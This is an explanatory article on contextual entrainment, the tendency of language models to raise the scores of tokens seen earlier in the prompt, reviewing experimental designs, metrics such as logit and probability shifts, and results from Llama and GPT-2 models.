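# Measuring contextual entrainment: how language models are shown to be pulled toward irrelevant tokens in their prompts

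## What contextual entrainment is, and what it is not

Contextual entrainment is the tendency of a language model to give a word a higher score because the word appeared earlier in the prompt, whether or not it is relevant to the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) coined the term in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, the unfinished sentence "Greece is located on the continent of" and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely next words. The model confidently gave the correct answer when the sentence appeared alone. When they put the true but irrelevant statement "Japan is in Asia." before it, the wrong answer "Asia" became the most likely next word. Adding only the word "Asia" still drew the model toward the wrong answer.

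In this example, the added text is the context and the unfinished sentence is the query. The correct answer is "Europe". "Asia" is the distractor, the word in the context, other than the correct answer, whose score the experimenter tracks.

The example is ambiguous because a person might well take a lone "Asia" before a question about continents as a hint. Users also mostly want a model to use what they put in the prompt. Most of the difficulty in measuring entrainment is in separating the pull of irrelevant tokens from this kind of reasonable use, and some of that difficulty comes from the definition itself.

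### How a model scores the next word

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For Llama-3.1-8B the name of Nigeria's capital, Abuja, begins with the token "Abu", so an experimenter who scores the model's next-token answer to a question about that capital in fact scores "Abu". At each position the model computes one raw number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. Writing z for a logit,

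p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The log-probability is the logarithm of p(t), which equals the logit minus the logarithm of that sum.

The difference between these quantities matters more than it may seem. Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, and some context raises the logit of "Asia" by 3 and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
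|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 5 | 0.84 | 5 | 0.27 |
| Asia | 3 | 0.11 | 6 | 0.72 |
| Africa | 2 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.01 |

"Europe" loses two thirds of its probability although its own logit has not changed. The log-probability of "Asia" rises from −2.17 to −0.33, a gain of 1.84 rather than 3, because the sum in the denominator has also grown. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change any of the probabilities. A token's logit can therefore rise while its probability stays the same or falls, if its competitors' logits rise as much or more. A practical advantage of log-probabilities is that the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

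The models in this literature are transformers, which are networks built in layers. For each token position, a transformer maintains a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and each layer adds something to it. Attention heads are among the parts that add to it. A head assigns a weight to each position it can draw on, collects information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

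The model computes each token's logit by multiplying the final vector in the stream by a column of weights belonging to that token, a formula given in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025). Because each head adds its output to the stream, a researcher can set one head's output to zero and see how the logits change. Niu and colleagues used this method to look for "entrainment heads", a small set of heads whose removal reduces contextual entrainment.

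### The definition

Niu and colleagues define contextual entrainment as a regularity in scores: language models give higher logits or probabilities to tokens that have appeared earlier in the context, "regardless of their relevance or semantic relation to the question". The comparison is with the same model's scores for the query alone, the no-context baseline. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, put this as a formula for the logit shift of a token t:

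Δ_t = logit(t | context and query) − logit(t | query alone)

A positive Δ for the distractor counts as entrainment. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) restates the idea in log-probabilities. It hypothesizes that the log-probability of every token in the context rises on average across many pairs of context and query, so a single prompt in which the distractor's log-probability falls does not refute the hypothesis.

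The original claim covers even random tokens. Placing "Promotion" before the question about Greece raises the logit of "Promotion" too. Niu and colleagues drew such words at random from a standard corpus of American English, and the average logit of the random word rose in all five models they tested. They call the phenomenon "mechanistic" because it occurs regardless of what the words mean; "Promotion" is not a plausible name for a continent. Meaning still affects the size of the increase, which was larger when the context stated a falsehood.

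The definition covers any token in the context, and Liu and Chu state their hypothesis for "every" token, but the experimenters tracked only a few tokens per prompt. In "Japan is in Asia." they tracked "Asia", the word in the answer slot, and did not report what happened to "Japan" or "in". The claim about every token therefore generalises from answer words and single random words. It may well be right, but the averages alone do not establish it.

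By definition, entrainment must also happen *because* the token appeared. But Δ compares a prompt that has some text in front with a prompt that has none, so it also includes any effect that adding text, relevant or not, has on the scores.

### Distraction

Before 2025, researchers already used the word "distraction" to mean that irrelevant material in the prompt makes a model do worse at its task. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues showed that language models made mistakes on grade-school maths problems they could otherwise solve when the problems included a sentence of irrelevant information. Distraction in this sense is a fall in performance, whereas entrainment is a change in the score of one token, and either can occur without the other.

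Entrainment without distraction is probably the more common case. Niu and colleagues report that distractors typically start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and that context multiplies it by 10 to 100. A distractor that starts at 1 in 100,000 and rises a hundredfold is still only at 1 in 1,000, and the model's answer stays the same. Distraction can also occur without entrainment. If a maths problem about apples includes a stray sentence about a neighbour aged 12, the model might wrongly add 12 to the number of apples. The irrelevant text would have caused the error, but the resulting total may not appear anywhere in the prompt.

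Niu and colleagues also criticize the older notion for relying on relevance. They list four sentences that could precede the question about Greece: "Messi is a football player", "Japan is in Asia", "Greece is in Asia" and "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". All four count as irrelevant because none contains the information needed to answer correctly, but they are unlikely to affect a model in the same way. A token's score measures such effects more finely than marking the answer right or wrong.

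Liu and Chu later used "distraction" more broadly than usual, for any change, up or down, that a context makes to the score of a response other than the context sentence itself. The ordinary sense covers only a drop in the score of a correct response.

### Induction copying

Transformers also copy sequences. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model tends to continue with "sat on the mat", because those words followed "The cat" earlier. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this to pairs of attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about the previous token into each position. The second, the induction head, can then find an earlier occurrence of the current token A, attend to the token B that followed it, and raise the logit of B. This works even on sequences of completely random tokens, so it cannot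 depend on word pairs memorised in training.

Niu and colleagues give two reasons for distinguishing entrainment from induction copying. Induction copying happens only when A reappears, whereas entrainment requires only that the token occurred in the prompt. Entrainment also varies with the meaning of the text, which has little effect on induction copying.

The first reason is stronger than the second, especially when the context is a lone random word. Olsson and colleagues proposed that similar heads also do a "fuzzy" kind of copying, in which the earlier passage merely resembles the current one. "Japan is in" resembles "Greece is located on the continent of" quite closely, so a fuzzy induction head, which would be sensitive to meaning, could promote "Asia" there. A context consisting only of "Promotion" offers no such match. Even for random words, though, the question is open. Kukreja and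 colleagues describe the lift that any previously seen token receives as consistent with induction circuits, but this is an interpretation, because they measured only the models' scores and did not examine individual heads.

### Knowledge conflict

Suppose the context is "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and the query asks for the capital of Germany. The prompt contradicts what the model learned in training about the fact being asked for, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. It isn't obvious how the model should answer, because a user who is writing an alternative history or correcting an outdated fact wants the answer from the prompt.

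Niu and colleagues also use that false sentence about Germany, but they follow it with a question about the capital of Nigeria. Nothing in this prompt contradicts what the model has learned about Nigeria, and neither Moscow nor Berlin is a plausible answer. If the scores for those two cities still rise, deference to the prompt is a poor explanation.

The later papers use "counterfactual" for a false context about the same subject as the query, whereas Niu and colleagues used a false context about a different subject. In Kukreja and colleagues' example, the context is "The capital of Germany is Munich." and the query is "The capital of Germany is". Liu and Chu likewise pair "Tokyo is part of France." with a question about Tokyo. A rise in the logit for "Munich" after Kukreja and colleagues' prompt could have at least three sources: the token appeared in the context, the context gave it as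 the answer, and the query repeats the exact words that came before it, which triggers induction copying. The logit shift alone can't show how much each contributed.

### Entrainment and priming in people

Researchers who study conversation already used "lexical entrainment" for the way two speakers settle on the same word for a thing. If one keeps calling a shoe "the loafer", the other soon does too. Neuroscientists use "brain entrainment" for neural activity that synchronizes with the rhythm of speech. Niu and colleagues chose "entrainment" because it seemed to fit the pattern in the models' outputs. They disclaim any link to either use or to human cognition in general, and they do not claim that people and models produce such patterns in the same way.

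Semantic priming comes from the same human literature, and some of the earlier experiments on language models were based on it. People respond faster to a word when a related word precedes it. *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2020) tested for a similar effect in BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it. The experiment put "airplane" before "I want to become a ___" and measured whether "pilot" became more probable than it did after an unrelated word, "table". It usually did when the sentence itself did little to narrow down the missing word. This is an effect of association, because "pilot" never appeared in the added text, whereas entrainment would make "airplane" itself more probable.

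Unlike the logit shift, their design cancels out any effect of merely prepending a word, because both prompts have a word in front and differ only in which word it is.

### Earlier tests with misleading words

The closest forerunner appeared more than five years before the term "contextual entrainment". In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) put a wrong word, which they called a misprime, and a question mark before fill-in-the-blank questions that the larger version of BERT had answered correctly. In "Talk? Birds can ___", the misprime changed BERT's answer from "fly" to "talk". The log-probability of "talk" rose from −2.8 to −0.2, or from about 6% to about 82% if these are natural logarithms.

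Kassner and Schütze mainly measured the loss of precision, in percentage points from a starting value of 100%. In the largest group of questions, 7,034 facts from Wikidata, a random word ("Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ___") lowered BERT's precision by 22.1 points. A word that correctly answered another question of the same type ("Somalia?") lowered it by 48.3. The largest drop, 59.9 points, came from wrong answers that BERT had already ranked high for that very question ("Prussia?"), which needed only a small boost to rank first. The drop was still 41.2 points when Kassner and Schütze inserted twenty neutral sentences, such as "Good to know.", between the misprime and the question.

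Kassner and Schütze concluded from the milder results with random words that the presence of a misprime does not in itself confuse the model. This does not contradict Niu and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Kassner and Schütze measured precision, which changes only when the wrong word overtakes the right one. In one example from their 2019 paper, "Pigeon? A beagle is a type of ___", BERT still ranked "dog" first, so the item counted as a success. But the score for "pigeon" had risen from −4.1 to −1.4, just below "dog" at −1.3. Niu and colleagues' later definition would clearly count this as entrainment.

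Pandia and Ettinger (2021), in *Sorting through the noise*, made the task harder by giving the model a fact that it needed. Their basic item reads "Sebastian lives in France. The capital of Sebastian's country is ___", and all the models they tested, versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, gave "Paris" a higher probability than the other capitals in the set. They then added up to three distracting statements about Sebastian or other people, such as "Rowan lives in Indonesia". They measured accuracy, the share of items in which the correct word was still more probable than every other word in its set, and also the correct word's probability with the distractors divided by its probability without them. A single distractor related in meaning sharply lowered both. Unrelated distractors, such as "Rowan drives a car", lowered the correct word's probability more gradually as more were added.

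Both measures track the correct word, so they show how much the distracting text hurts "Paris" but not which words gain the probability it loses. The results suggest that repetition does not fully explain the effect. Some distractors named a rival answer ("Rowan lives in Jakarta"), while others only pointed toward one ("Rowan lives in Indonesia"), so that "Jakarta" appeared nowhere in the text. Pandia and Ettinger found largely similar patterns for the two kinds and merged them in their main results. If distractors hurt accuracy only by raising the scores of tokens that appear in the text, naming Jakarta should have hurt it much more than naming Indonesia.

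## How irrelevant context is constructed for a test

Pandia and Ettinger's distractors were all irrelevant to the question, but the ones related to it in meaning harmed the models' performance much more than the rest. Researchers testing for entrainment therefore have to specify what kind of irrelevant text they use.

The four sentences that Niu and colleagues pair with the question about Greece all count as irrelevant, but for different reasons. "Messi is a football player" mentions neither Greece nor a continent. "Japan is in Asia" contains a word that could fill the blank, but applies it to another country. "Greece is in Asia" answers the question incorrectly. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense, so it contains no claim that could be true or false.

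Experiments divide irrelevant context into several types because the same wrong answer can have different causes. If a model says that Greece is in Asia after reading that Japan is in Asia, it seems to have picked up a stray word from the prompt. If the prompt said that Greece is in Asia, the model may simply have accepted the claim. Researchers generate these types of context in bulk from lists of facts.

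### The facts and the templates

The entrainment studies by Niu and colleagues, Kukreja and colleagues, and Liu and Chu all take their facts from the LRE dataset (short for "linear relational embedding"). Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) compiled it for *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, which tested whether a simple linear function can approximate how a model gets from a subject to a fact about it. Each entry is a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as Canada, capital, Ottawa. The dataset has about 11,000 triples in 47 relations: 26 factual, 8 common-sense (bananas are yellow), 6 linguistic and 7 that capture social biases (doctors are men). Each relation comes with templates, which are sentences with a gap for the subject that lead the model to supply the answer.

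Niu and colleagues kept 15 of the 47 relations. They dropped some because the facts were too obscure for their models, such as the arch-enemies of superheroes, and dropped the linguistic and bias relations because these had little to do with distraction. The 15 relations contain 3,661 triples, and the number per relation ranges from 24 for the capitals of countries to 947 for the continents of landmarks. Their detailed results include a sixteenth relation, the country a city is in. Liu and Chu, who applied the same selection rules, also count 16.

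An experimenter can pair each query with many contexts, so the number of possible prompts grows roughly with the square of the number of facts. Twenty-four capitals give at most 24 × 23 = 552 pairs of a context fact and a query fact, while 947 landmarks give up to 895,862, and using several templates multiplies both figures. Niu and colleagues capped each relation at 100,000 randomly chosen combinations. Their overall averages for Llama-3.1-8B match a plain mean over the 16 relations, in which the 24 capitals count as much as the 947 landmarks, regardless of the cap. Four relations about countries, with 102 facts in total, make up a quarter of the weight in that mean.

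Each triple lists only one correct answer, which is fine for capitals but not for questions with several correct answers. For "On the outside, apples are", the dataset accepts only "red", and Niu and colleagues note that the model sometimes prefers "green", which is also right. This affects distractors too, because a context fact must have a different answer from the one listed for the query, but that answer can also be correct for the query. If the context were "On the outside, pears are green", then "green" would count as a distractor for apples, even though a model that chose it would be giving a valid answer.

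For most relations, the context and the query use different templates. (The headings for the two sets in the paper's appendix are the reverse of how its examples use them.) The wording matters because a repeated phrase triggers induction copying, while entrainment is supposed to need no repeated phrase. In eight of the 15 relations, at least one pairing of templates repeats three or more words just before the answer. For company headquarters, every pairing does, because all the templates end in "in the city of". The relation for workplaces allows, for example, "A judge typically works at a courthouse. A nurse typically works at a". If "courthouse" scores higher with this context, induction copying could account for some or all of the increase. Many of the related prompts that Niu and colleagues used contain a repeated phrase.

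### Five contexts for one query

Niu and colleagues illustrate their design with the query "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", whose correct token is "orange". The table lists their four contexts for this query, under the names used here, and adds a fifth of the kind used in the later studies.

| Context type | Context | Distractor | What the context states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white | A true fact of the same kind about another subject |
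| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa | A true fact of another kind |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion | Nothing |
| Other-subject false | On the inside, bananas are green. | green | A falsehood about another subject |
| Same-subject false | On the inside, mangoes are green. | green | A wrong answer to the query |

Each prompt consists of the context, a space and the query. An irrelevant context must come from a relation that has no subjects or answers in common with the query's relation. For example, a fact about a capital can precede a question about fruit, but not a question about the largest city in a country. The random token comes from the Brown corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English from news, fiction, academic prose and other writing.

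Any two rows of the table usually differ in more than one way. The related and irrelevant contexts differ in topic, wording and whether the distractor could sensibly answer the query. The random contexts, unlike the irrelevant ones, contain no sentence. The tracked word also changes, and words from related contexts start with much higher scores than "Ottawa" or "Promotion". The cleanest comparison is between "bananas are white" and "bananas are green", where changing one word makes the true sentence false. For the false version, Niu and colleagues track the tokens "green", "orange" and "white", which is the true colour but no longer appears in the prompt.

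The types are also harder to separate in practice than in the table. For the query "The capital of Germany is", Kukreja and colleagues give "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." as a related context in one place and "The capital of France is Paris." in another. Only the second would count as related under Niu and colleagues' rule, because a landmark's location is a different relation from a country's capital. The Eiffel Tower sentence wouldn't count as irrelevant either, since Paris is a possible answer to a question about capitals. The sentence about France also repeats the query's wording, so it encourages induction copying, while the Eiffel Tower sentence mostly doesn't.

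Kukreja and colleagues also group irrelevant contexts with random tokens as lacking propositional content. But one of their irrelevant contexts, "Dolphins are mammals.", does express a proposition, just one unrelated to Germany. Their main finding is a contrast between "semantic" and "non-semantic" contexts, which would be more accurately described as a contrast between contexts that are relevant to the query's topic and contexts that aren't.

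### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

The literature uses "counterfactual" for both of the last two rows of the table. Niu and colleagues use the word for a falsehood about another subject, which they make by replacing the answer in a true fact with another answer from the same relation. They stress that their setting "does not present a conflict".

Kukreja and colleagues present their dataset as built by Niu and colleagues' method, but their counterfactual contexts contradict the correct answer. For example, they place "Sushi is a traditional dish from China." before the query "Sushi is a traditional dish from". Liu and Chu also keep the subject of the query and change the answer. A result for "counterfactual" context in either paper therefore does not replicate Niu and colleagues' result, even when the effect is in the same direction.

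When the false statement is about the same subject as the question, a model has good reasons to follow it, as in any knowledge conflict. A language model learns to continue text, and a document that contains the claim that sushi comes from China will probably repeat it. A model that answers "China" may therefore be following the prompt correctly. Entrainment is supposed to happen regardless of any information the context contains about the question, but here the context contains an answer. A false statement about another subject largely avoids this problem, although an obvious falsehood might lead the model to treat the whole text as fiction or a joke.

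One could measure how much obedience contributes by keeping the false answer and changing only the subject, as in "The capital of Austria is Munich." and "The capital of Germany is Munich." Before the query "The capital of Germany is", the sentence about Germany should make "Munich" more likely than the sentence about Austria does, because it both states an answer to the query and repeats its wording. Changing the query to "Germany's seat of government is the city of" would remove most of the repetition but keep the stated answer. Niu and colleagues tested only falsehoods about subjects other than the query's, and Kukreja and colleagues tested only falsehoods about the same subject, so neither made this comparison.

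Liu and Chu avoid the repeated phrase by asking full questions, such as "Which country is Tokyo in?", after statements such as "Tokyo is part of France." They took at most 50 facts from each relation and put half of them in a pool for contexts and half in a pool for queries, 297 in each. For these facts they used only two types of context, related and same-subject false. There is no irrelevant sentence and no random token, so this part of their study can't show what text on a different topic does. (They ran a second experiment with opinion statements based on the World Values Survey.)

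Another way to deal with the problem is to avoid false statements. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) use only true statements about another subject, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", because a falsehood would mix the reuse of earlier tokens with a conflict between the prompt and the model's stored knowledge. They describe the resulting test as "weaker but cleaner". It removes the knowledge conflict, but the context and the query share a template, so every prompt repeats the phrase that came before the distractor, which keeps the conditions for induction copying.

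How Zheng and Shi select cases also limits what their test can show. They measure the margin, which is the correct token's logit minus the distractor's. They keep a case only if the model prefers the correct token without the context and adding the context lowers the margin by at least 0.5. Of 2,280 test cases, 1,722 (75.5%) qualify. The share ranges from 48.8% for attributes of things to 91.9% for associations such as countries and capitals. The filter suits their purpose of testing whether removing attention heads undoes the effect, because that requires cases where the effect occurs. But the average fall of 3.86 they report for the benchmark comes from cases chosen because the margin fell, so it would overstate the effect on an ordinary prompt.

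### When a distracting context helps

Niu and colleagues found that an irrelevant context can also help a model answer correctly. Llama-3.1-8B's top responses to "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", because the phrase could as easily begin a travel brochure as a question about linguistics. When the researchers put "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" in front, the top responses became "Spanish", "Spain" and "Cast", the first piece of "Castilian". Although the context contains a wrong answer, "Russian", it made the right answer more likely by showing what kind of answer fits the query.

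The detailed figures for this relation suggest that the hint doesn't have to be about languages. The correct answer's average probability rose from 0.23 to 0.56 with either a related or an irrelevant context, but fell from 0.22 to 0.18 with a random token. Any plain factual sentence seems to have been enough to make the model treat the prompt as a list of facts rather than a brochure.

This doesn't hold for every relation. For currencies, only a related context helped. It raised the correct answer's probability from 0.19 to 0.51, while an irrelevant context left it almost unchanged at 0.18. Across all 16 relations, related contexts raised the correct answer's average probability in 12, and irrelevant contexts did so in only 2.

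An ambiguous query makes a poor baseline. If the query alone doesn't make clear what is being asked, adding context changes how the model interprets the question as well as exposing it to a new word. "Russian" may become more likely partly because the context suggests that the answer is a language, which would also make "French" and "Hindi" more likely. Tracking only the distractor can't separate this effect from an increase specific to the word that appeared, so it would help to also track a few languages that the context doesn't mention.

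### From text to images

*ENTRAP-VL* (Goyal and Das, 2026) extends the design to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In 800 of its dataset's 1,500 items, the image and question stay fixed and the added text varies. In the other 700, the question stays fixed and the image varies.

The added text is sorted by its association with the picture and by its truth. A text is "relatable" if it concerns something in the scene or associated with it, and "random" otherwise. For example, one item asks what flying creatures are visible above the Taj Mahal, and the answer is birds. Kites and drones are relatable because they fly, whereas cats and fish are random, even though they are animals, as birds are.

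With an image, a test can distinguish two kinds of false claim, which it can't do with a list of world facts. If a photograph shows a doormat that reads "welcome", the claim that it reads "departure" is false of this mat but could be true of another. Goyal and Das call such a claim contradictory. They reserve "counterfactual", which here takes yet another meaning, for claims that are false of the world in general, such as that mats reduce people's weight. The eight text conditions below are for a picture of a white bed and the question "What color is the bed?"

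| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Relatable, true | Two pillows on the bed are blue. |
| Relatable, contradictory | The bed is made of glass. |
| Relatable distractor | Lamps provide ambient lighting. |
| Random distractor | Masks help prevent infections. |
| Relatable, counterfactual | Beds can be squeezed like a sponge. |
| Random, counterfactual | Electric fans reverse gravity. |
| Relatable distractor, short | Lamps |
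| Random distractor, short | Masks |

Each condition has three statements per item, for a total of 19,200 pieces of added text, so a researcher can check whether an item gives consistent results. The short conditions correspond to Niu and colleagues' random token but improve on it by varying whether the word is associated with the scene. Comparing "Lamps" with "Masks" isolates the effect of that association, and comparing "Lamps" with the full sentence about lamps isolates the effect of using a sentence instead of a single word.

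The short words must also never be the correct answer, because otherwise repeating the word would look the same as answering correctly. This rule excludes answers that are right by coincidence, but a model might still take a lone word next to a picture as a hint from the user, just as it might with "Asia" before a question about Greece. Goyal and Das therefore go a little too far when they conclude that any pull toward a short word is unambiguously entrainment.

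The contradictory condition is ambiguous in the same way as same-subject false contexts in text. "The mat reads 'DEPARTURE'" gives a wrong answer to the question "What does the mat say?", so a model that repeats it may be deferring to the user. "The bed is made of glass" doesn't answer a question about colour. Both count as contradictory, so an average over the condition would mix statements that supply an answer with statements that don't. Researchers who use the dataset could avoid this by separating the two kinds first.

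The items with varying images use only three conditions, because a photograph isn't true or false the way a sentence is. For "A large gray animal with a trunk and tusks is an", the images show an elephant, a rhinoceros (large and gray, but the wrong animal) and a truck. Where possible, the curators chose distractors whose names share no part with the answer, so an item about an apple has a mango as its distractor rather than a pineapple.

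The baseline is the model's answer to the question with no image, since the question can be answered from general knowledge. For items with varying text, the baseline keeps the image and question but omits the added text. Goyal and Das count any deviation from the no-image answer as a sign of entrainment, even when the image shows the correct answer. This seems too broad, because a model that answers wrongly without an image and correctly after seeing the elephant has used the image well. Comparing the rhinoceros prompt with the truck prompt avoids this problem and cancels out any effect of merely adding an image, because both prompts have one.

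Goyal and Das provide the test set, definitions and suggested measurements, but they didn't run any models on the test set and make no claim about whether vision-language models show entrainment.

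## The change in a token's score at the next position

To measure the logit shift, Δ, for a given context and query, an experimenter runs the model twice, once with the context and once without. Each time, the experimenter records the tracked token's logit at the next position, where the answer would begin. The model doesn't have to generate any text, so the test takes little enough compute to repeat over many thousands of prompts.

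Researchers also express the change in a token's score as a difference in probability, log-probability or rank. The choice matters because the figures that Niu and colleagues published support opposite conclusions about which kind of context has the strongest pull, depending on the unit.

### Ways to express a shift

Take again the toy vocabulary of "Europe", "Asia" and "Africa", where a context raises the logit of "Asia" from 3 to 6 and leaves the others at 5 and 2. The same event looks like this on each scale:

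| Measure | How to compute it | Result for "Asia" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit shift, Δ | logit with context − logit without | +3 |
| Change in probability | p with − p without | +0.61 |
| Relative change in probability | (p with − p without) / p without | +5.3 |
| Log-probability shift | log p with − log p without | +1.84 |
| Log-odds shift | log[p / (1 − p)] with − the same without | +3 |
| Change in rank | place among all tokens, before and after | 2nd to 1st |
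| Change in margin | (correct − distractor) with − the same without | −3 |

Niu and colleagues report logits and probabilities, and they plot the relative change in probability as well. Kukreja and colleagues use the logit shift and the change in margin, which they call "relative advantage". Liu and Chu use log-probabilities. If Z is the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary, the log-probability shift of a token t is

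Δ log p(t) = Δ_t − Δ log Z

In the example log Z rises by 1.16.

Liu and Chu describe their version, which uses log-probabilities, as equivalent to the original definition, which uses probabilities. For a single prompt, the two measures always change in the same direction, because a logarithm rises whenever the probability does. But the hypothesis is about an average over many prompts, and the two averages can change in opposite directions. If a word's probability goes from 10% to 30% in one prompt and from 1% to 0.1% in another, its average probability rises from 5.5% to about 15%, while its average log-probability falls by 0.6.

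*Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of competing objectives in Llama-2, uses log-odds rather than log-probabilities because log-probabilities barely change near certainty. Going from 99% to 99.9999% takes a large change in the logits, but it adds only 0.01 to the log-probability, compared with 9.2 to the log-odds. For a distractor with a low probability p, 1 − p is close to 1 and the two measures nearly coincide, so the choice mostly affects correct tokens to which the model already gives a high probability.

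The change is easier to picture as a change in rank. For held-out facts about capitals, Niu and colleagues found that a distracting context moved the distractor in Llama-3.1-8B from an average rank of about 1,757 to about 38, while the correct token stayed in first place. The distractor's logit must have risen relative to those of many other tokens, because adding the same constant to every logit would leave all ranks unchanged. But rank is a poor guide to how close a token's score is to the top score. Even with the distracting context, the distractor's average logit was 7.69 below the correct token's.

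### The results for five models

Niu and colleagues tested four Llama models and the older GPT-2 XL. Each cell in the table gives the average logit shift of the distractor, followed by that of the correct token.

| Model | Related | Irrelevant | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.08 / +0.75 | +4.92 / −1.23 | +4.01 / −1.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +3.43 / +1.88 | +4.58 / +0.11 | +4.33 / −0.95 |
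| Llama-2-13B | +3.63 / +0.84 | +3.84 / −0.72 | +3.91 / −1.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | +4.10 / +1.19 | +3.05 / −1.06 | +1.89 / −2.18 |
| GPT-2 XL | +3.23 / +0.96 | +4.59 / −0.11 | +1.44 / −0.37 |

The distractor's logit rises in all 15 cells. In every model, the correct token's logit rises after a related context and falls after a random one. It also falls after an irrelevant context in every model except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained further to follow instructions. The models differ most in their response to a random word, whose own logit rises about three times as much in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as in GPT-2 XL.

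Niu and colleagues used paired t-tests to check that the shifts were not due to chance. A paired test takes the before-and-after difference for each prompt and divides the average difference by its standard error. Tokens start with very different scores, and comparing each token with itself removes those differences. Every shift was significant at p < 0.0001, meaning that if the true average shift were zero, a result this extreme would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The standard error shrinks as the number of prompts grows, so even a small shift can be significant. The two smallest in the table, +0.11 and −0.11, correspond to a change of only about 11% in a token's odds if the other logits stay the same.

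A separate comparison tests whether it matters that the context is true. After "Japan is in Asia", Niu and colleagues tracked "Asia", and after "Japan is in Africa" they tracked "Africa", each time with a question about Greece. The other-subject false context raised its own word more in all five models:

| Model | Shift after a true context | Shift after a false context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.70 | 4.72 |
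| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.26 | 4.65 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.60 | 4.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.04 | 4.93 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.88 | 3.38 |

The shift is 17% to 43% larger for the false contexts than for the true ones. The true-context figures are slightly lower than those for related contexts in the previous table, although Niu and colleagues describe the two settings as identical. They take the larger shift as a warning about misinformation, since a false statement seems to influence the model more than a true one even when the question is about something else.

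The difference is consistent, but falsehood may not fully explain it, because the two conditions track different words. A wrong answer drawn from the list of possible answers could start with a lower score, which may give it more room to rise. An experimenter could instead keep the word fixed and change the subject, tracking "green" after both "On the inside, kiwis are green," which is true, and "On the inside, bananas are green," which is false.

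### One case worked through

When the context is a random token, the averages for Llama-3.1-8B are:

| | Without context | With context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token's logit | 16.69 | 15.52 | −1.17 |
| Distractor's logit | 3.19 | 7.19 | +4.00 |
| Margin | 13.50 | 8.33 | −5.17 |

(Niu and colleagues give the distractor's shift as 4.01, presumably because they subtracted before rounding.)

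The margin has a direct interpretation. As *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes in a discussion of how to measure experiments on a model's internals, the difference between two logits equals the log-odds between the two tokens. This follows from the softmax formula, because both probabilities have the same denominator and it cancels:

p(correct) / p(distractor) = exp(z_correct − z_distractor)

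At a margin of 13.50, the correct token is about 730,000 times as probable as the random distractor. At 8.33, it is about 4,100 times as probable. The distractor's odds against the correct token have therefore risen by a factor of exp(5.17), or about 176. Most of this change comes from the rise in the distractor's score, which multiplies the odds by about 55. The fall in the correct token's score multiplies them by a further 3.2.

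The correct token still scores 8.33 logits above the distractor because it started so far ahead. That gap is more than twice what the distractor gained from appearing in the prompt. This comparison covers only two tokens, though. The correct token's average probability is 0.34 with the random word and 0.38 without it, so other tokens together have most of the probability in either case, and on some prompts one of them will be the most probable.

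These average logits can't be converted into average probabilities. With the random word in place, the average probabilities are 0.34 for the correct token and 0.00353 for the distractor, a ratio of about 96 to 1, compared with the 4,100 to 1 calculated from the average logits. Without the context, the ratio is about 1,100 to 1 instead of 730,000 to 1. The distractor's relative odds therefore improved about 12-fold when measured by average probabilities, compared with 176-fold when measured by average logits.

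Both calculations are correct, but they average different things. In a simple example with two prompts and only two possible tokens for each, the margin might be 0 on one prompt, giving the distractor a probability of 0.5, and 16 on the other, giving it a probability of practically zero. The average probability is then 0.25, but the average margin is 8, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0003. A few prompts on which the distractor has a substantial probability can thus dominate the average probability while hardly affecting the average logit. The figure of 176 is the geometric mean of the changes in odds, which is a fair summary of the typical prompt.

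Some of those unusual prompts may come from the random words themselves. If Niu and colleagues drew them from running text, common words such as "the" would come up often, and "the" is a natural continuation of many queries. Even without any context, it was among the model's top five continuations for "In Argentina, people speak the language of".

### Which context pulls hardest?

Kukreja and colleagues summarise Niu and colleagues' study as finding that related and false contexts produce stronger entrainment than irrelevant and random ones. They define entrainment as the logit shift, but irrelevant contexts produced a larger shift than related ones in four of the five models Niu and colleagues tested, all except Llama-2-7B. Random words also produced a larger shift than related distractors in two of the five.

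The summary does hold for the change in probability, where related contexts come first in all five models. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B show how far the ranking depends on the scale:

| | Related | Irrelevant | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor's logit without context | 8.94 | 3.05 | 3.19 |
| Logit shift | +4.08 | +4.92 | +4.01 |
| Fall in margin | 3.33 | 6.14 | 5.17 |
| Margin that remains | 4.45 | 7.49 | 8.33 |
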